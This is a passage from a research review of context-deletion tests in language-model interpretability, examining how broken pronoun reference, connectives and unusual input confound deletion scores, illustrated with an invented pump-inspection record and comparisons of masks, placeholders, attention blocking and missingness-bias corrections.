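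Small changes in wording can reverse these results. When Zhu and colleagues added "In fact" to the start of the sentence about the cow, all six models gave the sentence a higher probability after the statement that the farmer owned no cow. People's judgments hardly changed. "In fact" often follows a denial, so the models were probably responding to that pattern rather than to whether the cow existed. Deleting text can also create a match with a common pattern by chance, because it puts sentences next to each other that the writer had kept apart.

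Grammar helps a model rule out some wrong antecedents. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) measured the probabilities models assigned to pronouns after a singular or plural object. After a singular object, a Llama model gave "it" an average probability of 0.35 and "them" 0.01. After a plural object, the averages were 0.01 for "it" and 0.47 for "them". If a deletion left "it" with only plural nouns before it, the mismatch would probably raise the model's surprisal. In the pump record, though, "She" agrees with both Maria Okafor and Ruth Bell, so grammar doesn't rule out the wrong antecedent.

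Nearby words can also make an error look acceptable to a model. In "The waitress who sat near the girls were unhappy", the plural "girls" makes the wrong verb "were" seem less wrong to both people and models. People stop making this mistake when commas turn the clause about the girls into an aside. *Discourse Sensitivity in Attraction Effects* (Kim and Davis, 2025) found that only eight of 25 models also gave less weight to the aside. None of the six models with extra training in following instructions was among the eight, and none of the 25 passed all three of the study's tests of human-like behaviour. Larger models did no better than small ones. The experiment tested verb agreement, but a deletion can likewise bring an irrelevant noun close to a word that depends on a different noun.

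A model's expectations can depend on text much further back. Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, measured surprisal at phrases that referred back to something mentioned about 6 or about 15 sentences earlier. Surprisal in five open models, from GPT-2-XL to Mistral-24B, was generally lower when the antecedent was closer and when the title had made it the topic of the text. A similar object elsewhere in the story, such as a desk when the antecedent was a chair, slows human readers but had no consistent effect on the models. The experiments used only 16 to 19 texts each, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

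#### Breaking every chain of reference

The most careful of these experiments separated the effect of lost reference from that of odd wording. In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026) took English texts for which other researchers had recorded how long people spent reading each word. They replaced every person or thing that came up more than once with a pronoun. One altered passage says that customers left their tables "as he pushed open the doors" and that "only he stayed where he was". The passage is fluent, but readers can't tell the two men apart. For a control version, the researchers replaced about as many words, but only for people and things mentioned once. This produced clumsy phrases such as "pushed open them" but left the main characters identifiable.

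GPT-2 then calculated the surprisal of the original words after each kind of altered context. On the intact texts, higher surprisal helped to predict slower reading. Replacing repeated names with pronouns reduced this predictive power by between 16.5 and 42.4 per cent for the smallest GPT-2 model, depending on the texts and the measure of reading time. The control usually reduced it less, except in a set of very short passages. The effect also appeared only when the model had more than about ten tokens of context. GPT-2's predictions therefore depended partly on who was who, and the strange pronouns alone didn't explain the drop.

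Answers to questions changed much less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far larger model released in 2026, correctly answered all 60 questions about the original stories, 55 when the repeated names were removed, and 54 in the control version. Making the characters harder to track did no more harm than clumsy wording. A deletion test could still detect a change, because it measures the probability of an answer, which can fall while the answer stays correct. But the result is a reason not to assume that every break in a text affects the answer. Kajikawa and colleagues used different models for the two measurements, so their results don't show that one model's expectations shifted while its answers stayed the same.

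### Sentence order and connectives

Beyer and colleagues also shuffled 1,871 five-sentence stories and measured how often a model gave the shuffled version a higher average surprisal than the original. A model that ignored sentence order would score about 0.50. GPT-2 scored 0.86 when they shuffled all five sentences. When they shuffled only the context (the first four sentences) and measured surprisal on the last sentence, its score fell to 0.50. DialoGPT's score fell from 0.78 to 0.44. GPT-2 scored higher on conversations, with 0.96 for a full shuffle and 0.72 when only the context was shuffled.

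The version with a fixed ending has the same form as a deletion test, in which an investigator changes the context and measures the probability of a fixed response. A score of 0.50 means that surprisal rose about as often as it fell, though each change could still have been large. Changes like that would add noise to deletion scores without pushing them all in one direction. The researchers also found that the last sentence sometimes made sense after the sentence that shuffling had put before it, so some shuffled stories were still coherent at the point where surprisal was measured.

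Beyer and colleagues replaced connectives in passages from European Parliament debates, for example "however" with "since", and checked whether the words that followed became more surprising to GPT-2. The model scored about 0.85 on average when the original connective expressed time. For causal "since" and "as", the paper reports averages of 0.66 and 0.52, which would put "as" close to chance. However, the six scores it lists for each word average 0.78 and 0.61. The published averages match the sum of the six scores divided by seven instead of six. The lowest score, 0.28, came from replacing causal "as" with "since", which can mean the same thing, so the change may not have broken coherence. GPT-2 did worse on causal connectives than on temporal ones, but the gap is smaller than the published averages suggest.

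A model could succeed in these tests by knowing which events usually go together. Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025), in *WUGNECTIVES*, removed that help by using invented words. A reader can conclude that wugs are leafy vegetables from "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", and also from "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes." The researchers tested 17 open models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families on 8,880 such items. The models generally did better than chance with connectives of cause and time, but performed at chance with "although", "even though" and similar words. Models trained to reason before answering did best, though they too struggled with "although".

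A model that understands "so" is more likely to be misled when a deletion changes what the word connects. In the pump record, deleting sentence (3) leaves "So the launch was delayed" directly after the statement that Maria Okafor inspected the pump. A model that ignored "so" would infer only that both events happened. A model that draws conclusions from it, as most of these 17 did to some extent, may infer that the inspection caused the delay, even if the wording is not at all surprising to it. Better comprehension can therefore make an unnoticed change of meaning more likely to affect the answer, while making awkward text less likely to disrupt the model.

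### Deleted lines and sentences

Most of these experiments replaced words or moved sentences. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) instead removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. It gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 score of 71.2 per cent. F1 combines the share of missing lines a model found with the share of the lines it named that were really missing. Three of the models had almost perfect scores when asked to find lines added to poems instead. Removing fewer lines made the task harder, which suggests that a model may not notice the loss of one sentence.

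The newest of these models date from the first half of 2025, and later ones may do much better. The task is also a weak test of coherence, because the model compares two texts, and a list of numbers has no pronouns that could lose their referents. Deleting a line may still change the probabilities a model gives to the text after it, even if the model can't name the missing line.

The best case for deleting whole sentences comes from Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*. They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and made two shortened copies of each, one without a randomly chosen sentence and one without the same number of randomly chosen words. BERT converted every text into an embedding, a single list of numbers that classifiers often use as their input. The researchers then measured how far each set of shortened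 texts had moved from the originals, using the Wasserstein distance:

W₁(P, Q) = the smallest possible average of ‖x − y‖

Here P is the set of embeddings of the shortened texts and Q is the set for the originals. Each x from P is paired with a y from Q, and the distance is the average gap between partners in the pairing that makes this average smallest. The distance was 4.1 after deleting sentences and 8.6 after deleting words. BERT thus placed texts with a missing sentence about half as far from the originals as texts with missing words, although both versions had lost the same number of words.

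In a second experiment, researchers trained a classifier to use embeddings to tell original passages from ones missing either a sentence or five words. They tested embeddings from four models (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) on text from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, Reddit and the *New York Times*. The classifier could usually detect the five missing words, but it did little better than guessing when a sentence was missing. The exception was RoBERTa, whose embeddings allowed the classifier to detect many of the sentence deletions. Sentences in the Wikipedia passages average about 27 words, so removing a whole sentence was harder to detect even though it usually removed much more text.

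Rychener and colleagues also found that deleting sentences gave better explanations than deleting words. They used classifiers that decide whether a passage answers a question, so the sentence containing the answer should matter most. With ten shortened texts per passage, their method scored 88.6 out of 100 for picking out that sentence. LIME, which deletes words, scored 37.7 with ten shortened texts and 58.0 with a hundred. More natural input may have helped, but so did having far fewer combinations to search, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A passage of five sentences has about 30 possible combinations of kept and deleted sentences, while one of 138 words has more than 10⁴¹ combinations of kept and deleted words.

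These results support deleting sentences rather than words. They give weaker support to the researchers' further claim that texts with a missing sentence remain normal input for a model. A distance of 4.1 is smaller than 8.6, but the researchers set no threshold below which a text counts as normal. They also chose the sentences at random. Many would have had no other sentence depending on them, and averaging in these harmless deletions could hide a minority of damaging ones. Each text lost only one sentence, whereas ContextCite removes about half. All four models are encoders from 2018 to 2020, which turn a text into numbers and don't write answers. Rychener and colleagues themselves suggest deleting whole paragraphs when a long text has strong links between its sentences.

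A single embedding per text is also poorly suited to detecting changes of meaning. Neither experiment tested whether the remaining sentences still meant the same thing. Without sentence (2), the pump record is an ordinary text in which Ruth Bell designs a pump and finds a crack in it. A classifier would be right to judge it normal, but the model would still take the wrong person to have found the crack.

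## How can broken coherence mislead a conclusion about reliance?

A deletion score can combine three effects: the loss of the deleted sentence's information, a change in what other sentences mean, and the model's reaction to unusual text. An investigator who uses the score to measure how much the model used that information assumes the other two effects are zero.

### Content, dependence and abnormality

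The content effect is the change in output caused by losing what the deleted sentence says. It appears almost by itself in a type of UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzle that gives solvers sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations and asks them to translate new ones. The examples don't refer to one another, so deleting one doesn't change what the others mean. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deleted one example from each of 53 such puzzles. In a Pali puzzle, one example contains the only occurrence of *hoti* ("is"), and without it nobody could work out the answers to two of the questions. In an Abawiri puzzle, the deletion made no difference because the other examples contained the same words and construction.

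The dependence effect is the change in output that occurs because surviving sentences lose or change their meaning. Without sentence (2) of the pump record, "She" in sentence (3) seems to refer to Ruth Bell. A model that uses (3) to answer a question may then change its answer, even though the wording of (3) is the same.

The abnormality effect is the change caused by the model's reaction to unusual text, separate from any effect of the lost information. The best evidence for it comes from experiments that delete words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o gave its most common answer to 38 per cent of the intact pairs and 65 per cent of the pairs without nouns, and its accuracy fell by 28.2 percentage points. The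 fall shrank to 20.9 points when the researchers subtracted each answer's average score across all the pairs, which cancels a constant preference for one answer. About a quarter of the drop therefore came from a drift towards one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro drifted further, giving the same answer to 52 per cent of the intact pairs and 87 per cent of the pairs without nouns.

These figures are only a rough guide to sentence deletion. Removing every noun does much more damage than removing one sentence, and the two OLMo 3 models in the same study drifted less. A drift towards one answer can also be a sensible response to lost information. Someone who couldn't see the nouns might say more often that neither sentence bears on the other.

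The dependence effect is a real form of reliance. If a model needs (2) to work out who "She" is, its output relied on (2), even if the March inspection had no bearing on the answer. An engineer deciding whether (2) can safely be cut from a prompt should count this effect. It misleads only someone who concludes that the model used the sentence's own content, for example when deciding which facts led to a recommendation.

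The abnormality effect is an artefact for both purposes. If the model becomes less confident because the text looks broken, any other deletion that left a similar gap would have had the same effect, so the drop in confidence is not evidence about (2) in particular.

The three effects may not simply add up to the total, partly because they can work in opposite directions. Suppose the question is "Did the March inspection lead to the delay?" Deleting (3) removes the crack that explains how the inspection led to the delay, which should make "yes" less likely. But the deletion also puts "So the launch was delayed" directly after the inspection, which should make "yes" more likely. The score could be close to zero even though both effects are large.

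Broken links can also change the size of the content effect, so it may differ from the effect measured in a text with working links. A model that has already identified the wrong person, for example, may depend more heavily on a date or place that would otherwise have been a minor detail.

### Separating the effects in the pump record

All the probabilities in this example are invented. An investigator gives a model the pump record and asks, "Was a fault found before the launch was delayed?" The answer is in (3) and (4). The probability of "yes" is 0.95 with the full record and 0.80 without (2).

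The drop could occur even if the model didn't use the fact that Maria Okafor inspected the pump in March. Without (2), the designer seems to have found the crack, perhaps in an early prototype, so the model may be less sure that the crack counts as a fault in the pump. An investigator who overlooks this might conclude that the model used that fact.

To tell these explanations apart, the investigator can rewrite the surviving sentences so that none of them needs (2):

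> Ruth Bell designed the pump. Maria Okafor found a crack in the pump's seal. Because of the crack, the launch was delayed. In June, Anna Lind inspected the pump.

The probability of "yes" for this version is 0.94. The investigator also needs a version that keeps (2) and makes the same rewrites, in case the new wording alone affects the answer. The probability of "yes" for that version is 0.95.

| Wording of the other sentences | With (2) | Without (2) |
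|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With (2) in place, rewriting the other sentences neither helps nor harms the answer. This needs checking because "Because of the crack" states the cause more plainly than "So", and a full name is clumsy where a pronoun would do. The older models that Beyer and colleagues tested showed no clear preference for the pronoun, but other models may differ.

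In the rewritten versions, deleting (2) lowers the probability by only 0.01. No other sentence needs (2) any more, so this is an estimate of the content effect. In the original wording, the same deletion lowers it by 0.15. The difference between the two drops is what the broken links contributed:

(0.95 − 0.80) − (0.95 − 0.94) = 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.14

The original score therefore greatly overstates the model's use of the March inspection. The content effect makes up about 7 per cent of the drop in probability and about 12 per cent of the drop in log(p / (1 − p)), the scale that ContextCite uses.

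The remaining 0.14 still combines dependence with abnormality, because a broken link can change the meaning of a text and also make it look odd. To estimate the abnormality effect, the investigator can break a link between sentences that are irrelevant to the question. Suppose the full record ends with two more sentences, "Clara Voss repainted the hall. She chose green." Deleting the first makes "She" seem to be Anna Lind, just as deleting (2) makes "She" seem to be Ruth Bell. But who chose the paint doesn't affect whether anyone found a fault. If this deletion lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.93, the estimated abnormality effect is 0.02, which leaves 0.12 for dependence.

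*Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models* (2020) broke coherence in a similar way, by replacing a pronoun with one that couldn't refer to anything in the previous sentence. This can test a model's reaction to a bad pronoun without deleting a sentence. With either method, an estimate from an irrelevant break applies to a relevant one only if the model reacts about equally to both. A model might react more strongly to a break near the end of the text, just before the question, so testing one irrelevant sentence isn't enough. Testing several in different positions would show how much the reaction varies.

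#### What the rewrites put back

The rewritten sentences repeat some of the deleted information. "Maria Okafor found a crack" contains a name that originally appeared only in (2). This does little harm when the question is whether anyone found a fault, but it matters if the question is "Who found the crack?" In the original record, the model has to combine the name in (2) with the pronoun in (3) to answer. The rewritten record contains the full answer in one sentence, so deleting (2) from it would have no effect, and the investigator would estimate a content effect of zero for the sentence that originally supplied the name.

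In such cases, researchers partly choose where to draw the line between a sentence's content and the information that later text depends on. The name is part of the content of (2), but readers also need it to know who "She" refers to. The control measures only the effect of information that the rewrites don't carry over, so researchers should report what the rewrites did carry over.

Software can speed up this rewriting, which is slow by hand. Choi and colleagues trained a model that sorts sentences into those that already stand alone, those that could after editing, and those that can't, and then rewrites the second group. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) instead prompts a language model to make a sentence understandable while staying as close as possible to the original. One of its prompts also asks the model to fill in implicit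 information, which is risky for this control because the model might restore what the investigator meant to delete.

An investigator would have to leave out the sentences that small edits can't repair. These often depend heavily on their neighbours, so an average over the rest would probably understate the dependence effect.

### When the score is too low

Broken coherence can also hide a sentence's contribution. Suppose the investigator asks, "Did anyone inspect the pump before June?" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 with the full record and 0.95 without (2) (these numbers are also invented). The drop of 0.02 suggests that (2) hardly mattered, although it is the only sentence that reports an earlier inspection. The probability stays high because "again" in (5) presupposes an earlier inspection, and a model that accommodates the presupposition can still answer "yes".

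The result of the control can depend on how the investigator rewrites a single word. The rewritten record leaves out "again", and without (2) the probability might be only 0.55, since finding a crack is only weak evidence of an inspection. If the probability with (2) is still 0.97, the estimated content effect is 0.42, compared with the original 0.02. But an investigator who had replaced "again" with "after its inspection in March" would have put the answer back and found almost no effect.

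A drop of 0.42 shows that (2) can supply the answer when "again" is missing, but it doesn't prove that the model used (2) when it read the full record. With both available, the model may have used either or both, and the probabilities alone can't distinguish these cases. The small score understates the model's use of (2) only if the model did use it.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis showed that the effect of a deletion depends on what other clues the text contains. They assembled two sets of new sentence pairs. In one set, the second sentence could contain hints common in MNLI, such as a "not" that tends to signal a contradiction. The instructions for the other set ruled out the best-known hints. All eight language models answered at least 93 per cent of the intact pairs correctly in both sets. Without nouns, they kept 50 to 75 per cent of their above-chance performance on the set that allowed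 hints and 37 to 57 per cent on the other, and every model kept more on the set that allowed hints. The two sets also differed in other ways, including sentence length, but the pattern reversed for the seven models tested with only nouns and verbs left, which removes words like "not".

Knowledge from training can also keep a deletion score low. In the same study, six models answered yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test that supplies passages of evidence. Without any of the evidence, they kept 64 to 89 per cent of their above-chance performance, probably because they already knew much of the biology.

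A false link between a word and an earlier event can hide the loss of deleted text as well as a true link can. Takmaz and colleagues switched off 25 attention heads, components that carry information between words, in a GPT-2 model reading the stories about who "again" eats an apple. Surprisal changed both in the stories where "again" made sense and in those where an irrelevant apple made it seem to make sense, but not in the stories with no earlier apple. The researchers concluded that the same heads probably handle real and illusory links. They had chosen those heads because their attention differed most between the two kinds of story where "again" made no sense, so the result suggests a mechanism but doesn't fully explain it. If the result holds more widely, a model may connect "again" to the wrong event in much the same way as to the right one, and its output may show little sign of the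 difference.

### The dispute over off-distribution inputs

Researchers who study classifiers have argued about whether a deletion test measures lost information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that deleting part of an input makes it unlike the model's training data. If accuracy then falls, the cause could be the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

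Their main evidence comes from images. ResNet-50, an image classifier, labelled 76.68 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of each picture's pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a network of the same design trained from scratch on pictures altered this way reached 63.53 per cent. The altered pictures still contained enough information to label most of them correctly, so missing information accounts for at most about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost. It lost the rest because it couldn't handle pictures of that kind.

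This is strong evidence that the abnormality effect can be very large, but it doesn't indicate how large the effect is for sentence deletion, which usually leaves far more of the input intact and often leaves ordinary prose.

Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset in which they knew the useful measurements in advance. They generated each example as follows:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

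Here x is a list of 16 measurements, and the label depends only on whether z is positive. The noise η affects all 16 measurements, and ε adds a little more. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four measurements contain any information about z. The researchers trained a linear model, then removed measurements from its input, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly, although a new model trained without those twelve did just as well. They took the drop as a sign that testing without retraining gives wrong results.

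The formula supports another interpretation. The twelve measurements contain the shared noise η, so a linear model can use them to estimate that noise and subtract it from the four useful ones. Removing the twelve leaves that noise in. The original model relied on them to interpret the other measurements, not for information about the label. Sentence (2) has the same role in the pump example. A newly trained model doesn't need the twelve because it learns to cancel the noise by comparing the four useful measurements with one another. Its success shows that the task can be done without the twelve, but not that the original model didn't use them.

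#### The reply about a fixed model

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) rejected the claim that the cause of the fall is ambiguous. They argued that, for a single trained model, the investigator's change to the input caused the change in the prediction. The model might have responded differently if it had been trained on such inputs, but then it would have been a different model.

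They are right that deleting (2) lowered this particular model's probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.80 in the invented example. But the deletion both removed a fact about March and gave "She" a new referent, and the drop alone doesn't show which of these was responsible. An investigator can separate the two by changing the text and keeping the model the same, as in the rewritten record. It therefore makes sense to ask what a fixed model responded to, even if we can't sensibly ask how it would have behaved after different training.

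Hase and colleagues object to off-distribution inputs for a different reason. People expect an importance score to reflect what a model learned from its data. But on inputs unlike anything in training, the output may depend heavily on the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and on what they call the model prior, the tendencies that come from the designer's choices rather than the data. They call such scores "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the scores don't mean what people take them to mean.

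Their example is a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To score a word, the investigator replaces it with a mask, a special symbol that never appears in the sentiment data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models trained from different seeds both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The word's importance, measured as the drop in probability, is then 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although their outputs match for every word in the dictionary. BERT's earlier general training included the mask, so its response isn't wholly arbitrary, but it was never trained to give the mask a sentiment label.

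The argument is convincing for that example, but the experiments support it only indirectly because they compare two kinds of training rather than different seeds. Hase and colleagues compared ordinary BERT models with models also trained on texts with many words hidden. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they used random search to look for the words whose removal most reduced confidence. Removing those words lowered confidence by 55.78 points in the ordinary models and 31.62 in the specially trained ones, so familiarity with altered text changed the score a great deal.

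The 95 per cent confidence intervals around these averages provide a little more evidence that seeds mattered less once models had seen altered text. Each average covers ten seeds, and its interval reflects variation between both seeds and texts. After the special training, the interval on BoolQ narrowed from ±3.71 points to ±3.06. It also narrowed on the other four datasets in the main comparison, most sharply on Evidence Inference, a set of medical questions, where it went from ±6.00 to ±3.15. But the average scores also fell, which could narrow the intervals by itself, and the published intervals don't separate variation between seeds from variation between texts.

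#### Why natural text doesn't solve the problem

Both arguments concern inputs that differ from the training data. They apply most clearly to heavy deletions, such as the few snippets left in a sufficiency test or some of the half-empty texts ContextCite produces. They apply much less to the pump record without (2), which is four ordinary English sentences. A model that takes "She" to refer to Ruth Bell is using what it learned about English pronouns, which is the kind of influence Hase and colleagues say people expect a score to reflect.

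The score can still mislead an investigator because the pronoun's meaning has changed. A method that makes shortened texts look more natural may reduce the abnormality effect without changing the dependence effect. It could even increase the dependence effect if it turns a noticeable gap into a fluent false statement.

### How large is the dependence effect?

No published study appears to have varied how much the other sentences depend on a deleted sentence while holding the lost information fixed, so the size of this confound for sentence deletion is unmeasured.

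In the closest design, Kajikawa and colleagues used pronouns to replace either recurring people and things or those mentioned only once. The two versions changed similar amounts of text but lost different information, and the researchers note that both were unlike GPT-2's training data. The experiment also measured fit to human reading times, which is weak evidence of how much a deletion would change an answer.

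Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, deleted whole sentences one at a time and measured how well a language model then predicted a later passage. Most of the study used Llama-3.1-8B. When a sentence was within 32 tokens of the passage, deleting it made prediction worse about 90 per cent of the time. Beyond 500 tokens, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected if prediction changed at random.

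Barenholtz then compared sentences at the same distance from the passage. In fiction, deleting one of the first two sentences did slightly more harm than deleting a later one. The difference was about a tenth of a sentence's average influence, and it did not appear in transcripts of TED talks. Barenholtz suggests that opening sentences in fiction introduce characters who come up again, so deleting those sentences leaves later mentions of the characters without a referent.

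That would be a small dependence effect, but the comparison can't establish it. An opening sentence that introduces a character usually also says something about them, so deleting it removes content too. The analysis covered only 15 documents of each type, and it grouped sentences by position, not by whether anything depended on them. In the pump record, the next sentence needs sentence (2), even though (2) doesn't introduce a long story. Averaging by position would mix sentences like (2) with many that nothing depends on.

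## Do masks, placeholders or output corrections avoid the problem?

Cutting sentence (2) from the pump record closes up the text and leaves no sign of where the sentence was. Other methods mark the gap, keep the remaining text in its original position, or correct the model's output afterwards. They mostly target the abnormality effect, the model's reaction to unusual text, though some also change how the model interprets the remaining text.

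### Masks and visible placeholders

Deleting a sentence shifts every later token to an earlier position, which can affect a language model's calculations because they depend on tokens' positions as well as their identities. To keep the original length, an investigator can replace each token of the sentence with a mask token. BERT was trained to predict the words hidden by mask tokens, but its training text rarely contained a whole sentence of them in a row. Models that write from left to right, including most chatbots, usually have no mask token, so investigators use blank tokens or a made-up word instead.

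The choice of filler can affect the result more than the choice of sentence to hide. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models questions along with 15 quotes from a long document, about ten of them text and the rest images. They hid some of the quotes and measured how far the log probability of the model's original answer fell. One filler replaced every token of a passage with the average embedding, so that each token became the same list of numbers. Hiding a random passage this way lowered the log probability by 1.70 nats (natural-log units) per answer token, whichever passage it was, making each token about 5.5 times less likely. With blank tokens as the filler, the drop was only 0.03 nats.

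For comparison, hiding the quote that their method ranked as most important caused a loss of 0.31 nats for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with neutral fillers. The average embedding therefore did more than five times as much damage as hiding that quote. The 0.03 figure is more encouraging because most random passages have little to do with the answer, which suggests that blank tokens cause only a small abnormality effect. But these were whole passages, and other passages probably depended on them less than (3) depends on (2).

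A visible placeholder is a marker, often in ordinary words, that tells the model something is missing:

> Ruth Bell designed the pump. (One sentence removed.) She found a crack in the seal.

A careful reader would now hesitate to take "She" for Ruth Bell, because the missing sentence may have introduced someone else. The placeholder doesn't supply the right name, but it shows where text is missing, so the change of meaning is easier to notice. It also shows that someone has edited the record, which could make a model less sure of every answer.

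Models do use such markers. When Fu and colleagues tested whether models could identify deleted lines, putting a "missing line" marker at each gap raised performance by 35.7 per cent on average. They suggest that a plain cut leaves nothing at the gap for the model to attend to. But the result doesn't show whether a marker would stop a model from linking "She" to Ruth Bell.

### Blocking attention

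An investigator can also leave the sentence in the input and prevent the model from reading it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer updates a token's internal state by mixing in information from other tokens. The share that token i takes from token j is its attention weight:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

Here s(i, j) is a relevance score that the model computes, and the sum covers every token that i can attend to. Setting s(i, j) to minus infinity makes the weight zero.

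Blocking attention to one token raises the weights on the others, because the weights must still add up to 1. If a token gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three others, blocking the first raises the second and third to 0.6 and 0.4. Subtracting only the first token's contribution would leave them at 0.3 and 0.2. A change in output after blocking may therefore come partly from the extra weight on other tokens. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context harms a model's answers, treats blocking and subtraction as separate interventions.

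#### How later tokens leak the hidden sentence

In a left-to-right model, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Attamba* (2024) points out that information builds up across positions, so each position's state can reflect everything before it. The model processes "She" in (3) after (2), so its state for "She" may already include the fact that she is Maria Okafor.

If the investigator blocks only the answer's tokens from attending to (2), the answer can still get the name by attending to "She". To hide (2) completely, the investigator must block every later token from attending to it in every layer, including the tokens in the rest of the record, the question and the answer. In a model such as BERT, which reads in both directions, the investigator must block the earlier tokens too.

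After a complete block, (2) has no effect on how the model processes the later text. The calculation is the same as if the investigator had deleted (2) but kept every other token's original position number. "She" therefore loses its antecedent, as it does after a plain cut. The block avoids shifting the later text but leaves a gap in the position numbers, and it does not remove the dependence effect.

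A partial block instead tests whether the answer draws on (2) directly. The model can still connect "She" to Maria Okafor, so the pronoun keeps its meaning. But a low score could mean either that the model didn't use (2) for its answer or that it got the same information through later tokens. Readers can't tell whether two studies that report blocking attention to a sentence measured the same thing unless both specify which tokens the block covered. Liaw and colleagues, who fade tokens out gradually by adjusting attention scores, note that researchers have no agreed way to implement this kind of removal.

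### An early comparison of removal methods

In 2021, Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, which are small by current standards. They trained each model from ten random seeds on two tasks. In SNLI the classifier decides how two sentences relate, and in SST-2 it decides whether a short text is positive or negative. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Because every method removed the same tokens, the researchers attributed any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered text was to the model.

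Attention masking, the paper's term for a complete block, and mask tokens did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 points for BERT and up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, deleting tokens was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa, and replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens for BERT. The fifth method, which averages predictions over words that another model proposes for the gaps, regularly fell more than 10 points behind the best.

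These experiments removed scattered tokens, not whole sentences. Deleting single words can join the words on either side into a new phrase. For example, deleting the two middle words of "not dull but funny" leaves "not funny", whereas masking them keeps "not" and "funny" apart. Some of the advantage of masks may therefore come from avoiding such changes of meaning, not just from giving the model more familiar input.

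Deleting a whole sentence leaves the grammar of the other sentences intact, so masks have less grammar to preserve. A row of masks as long as a sentence might be more unusual input for a model than the text with the sentence removed. Rychener and colleagues found that deleting a sentence moved BERT's embeddings less than deleting scattered words, which makes this more plausible. Hase and colleagues recommend masks for models without special training, which is reasonable for words but needs a separate test for sentences.

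### The "[SKIP]" experiment

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, removed larger units of text from chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They had DeepSeek-R1-7B reason through mathematics problems, then split its reasoning into steps at the blank lines. They ranked the steps by average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each next token as it wrote. They then removed the lowest-entropy steps, gave the model the question and the shortened reasoning, and had it write only the final answer.

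The table gives the share of correct answers for four ways of treating the removed steps. With the full reasoning, 74 per cent of answers were correct.

| Replacement for each removed step | 80% of steps removed | 90% of steps removed |
|---|---|---|
| "[SKIP]" | 74% | 70% |
| "and then" | 74% | 70% |
| A generic mask marker | 74% | 68% |
| Nothing | 74% | 68% |

Li and colleagues conclude that marking an omitted step is critical for coherent reasoning when most of the steps are gone, but their evidence is very thin. The sample was 50 problems, so a gap of two percentage points is a single problem. The mask marker also signals that something is missing, yet it did no better than a plain cut. The test was also easy for every method, because low-entropy steps are predictable and the model could probably do without most of them.

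On the same 50 problems, Li and colleagues also replaced the steps with the highest entropy, and accuracy began to fall immediately. Once more than 40 per cent of the steps were gone, the model was less accurate than it was with no written reasoning. Lost information doesn't easily explain this, since part of a chain of thought contains more information than none. The remaining steps seem to have done harm, perhaps because they relied on results that were no longer there. Every gap carried a "[SKIP]" marker, so marking the gaps was not enough to prevent this.

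They also found that removing whole steps from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-14B did less damage than removing single low-entropy tokens. Accuracy held up when they removed steps containing up to 40 per cent of the tokens, but fell sharply when they removed 20 per cent of the tokens one by one. They argue that losing small words and operators can make an important step unreadable. Like Rychener and colleagues' work, this result supports cutting at natural boundaries, but it doesn't show that the remaining steps kept their meaning.

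### Missingness bias

An investigator can also leave the damaged input as it is and correct the model's output. This correction targets missingness bias, a term from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a study of image classifiers. One such classifier detected a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. If a classifier shifts towards the same label whichever part of the input is missing, its deletion scores partly measure that shift.

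Let p(c) be the share of intact inputs to which a classifier gives the label c, and let q(c) be the share after random parts of the inputs have gone. Then

missingness bias = Σ q(c) · ln(q(c) / p(c))

where the sum covers all the labels. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if each label is as common on damaged inputs as on intact ones. Suppose a classifier answers "no" to half of the intact texts and to 80 per cent of the damaged ones. The bias is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

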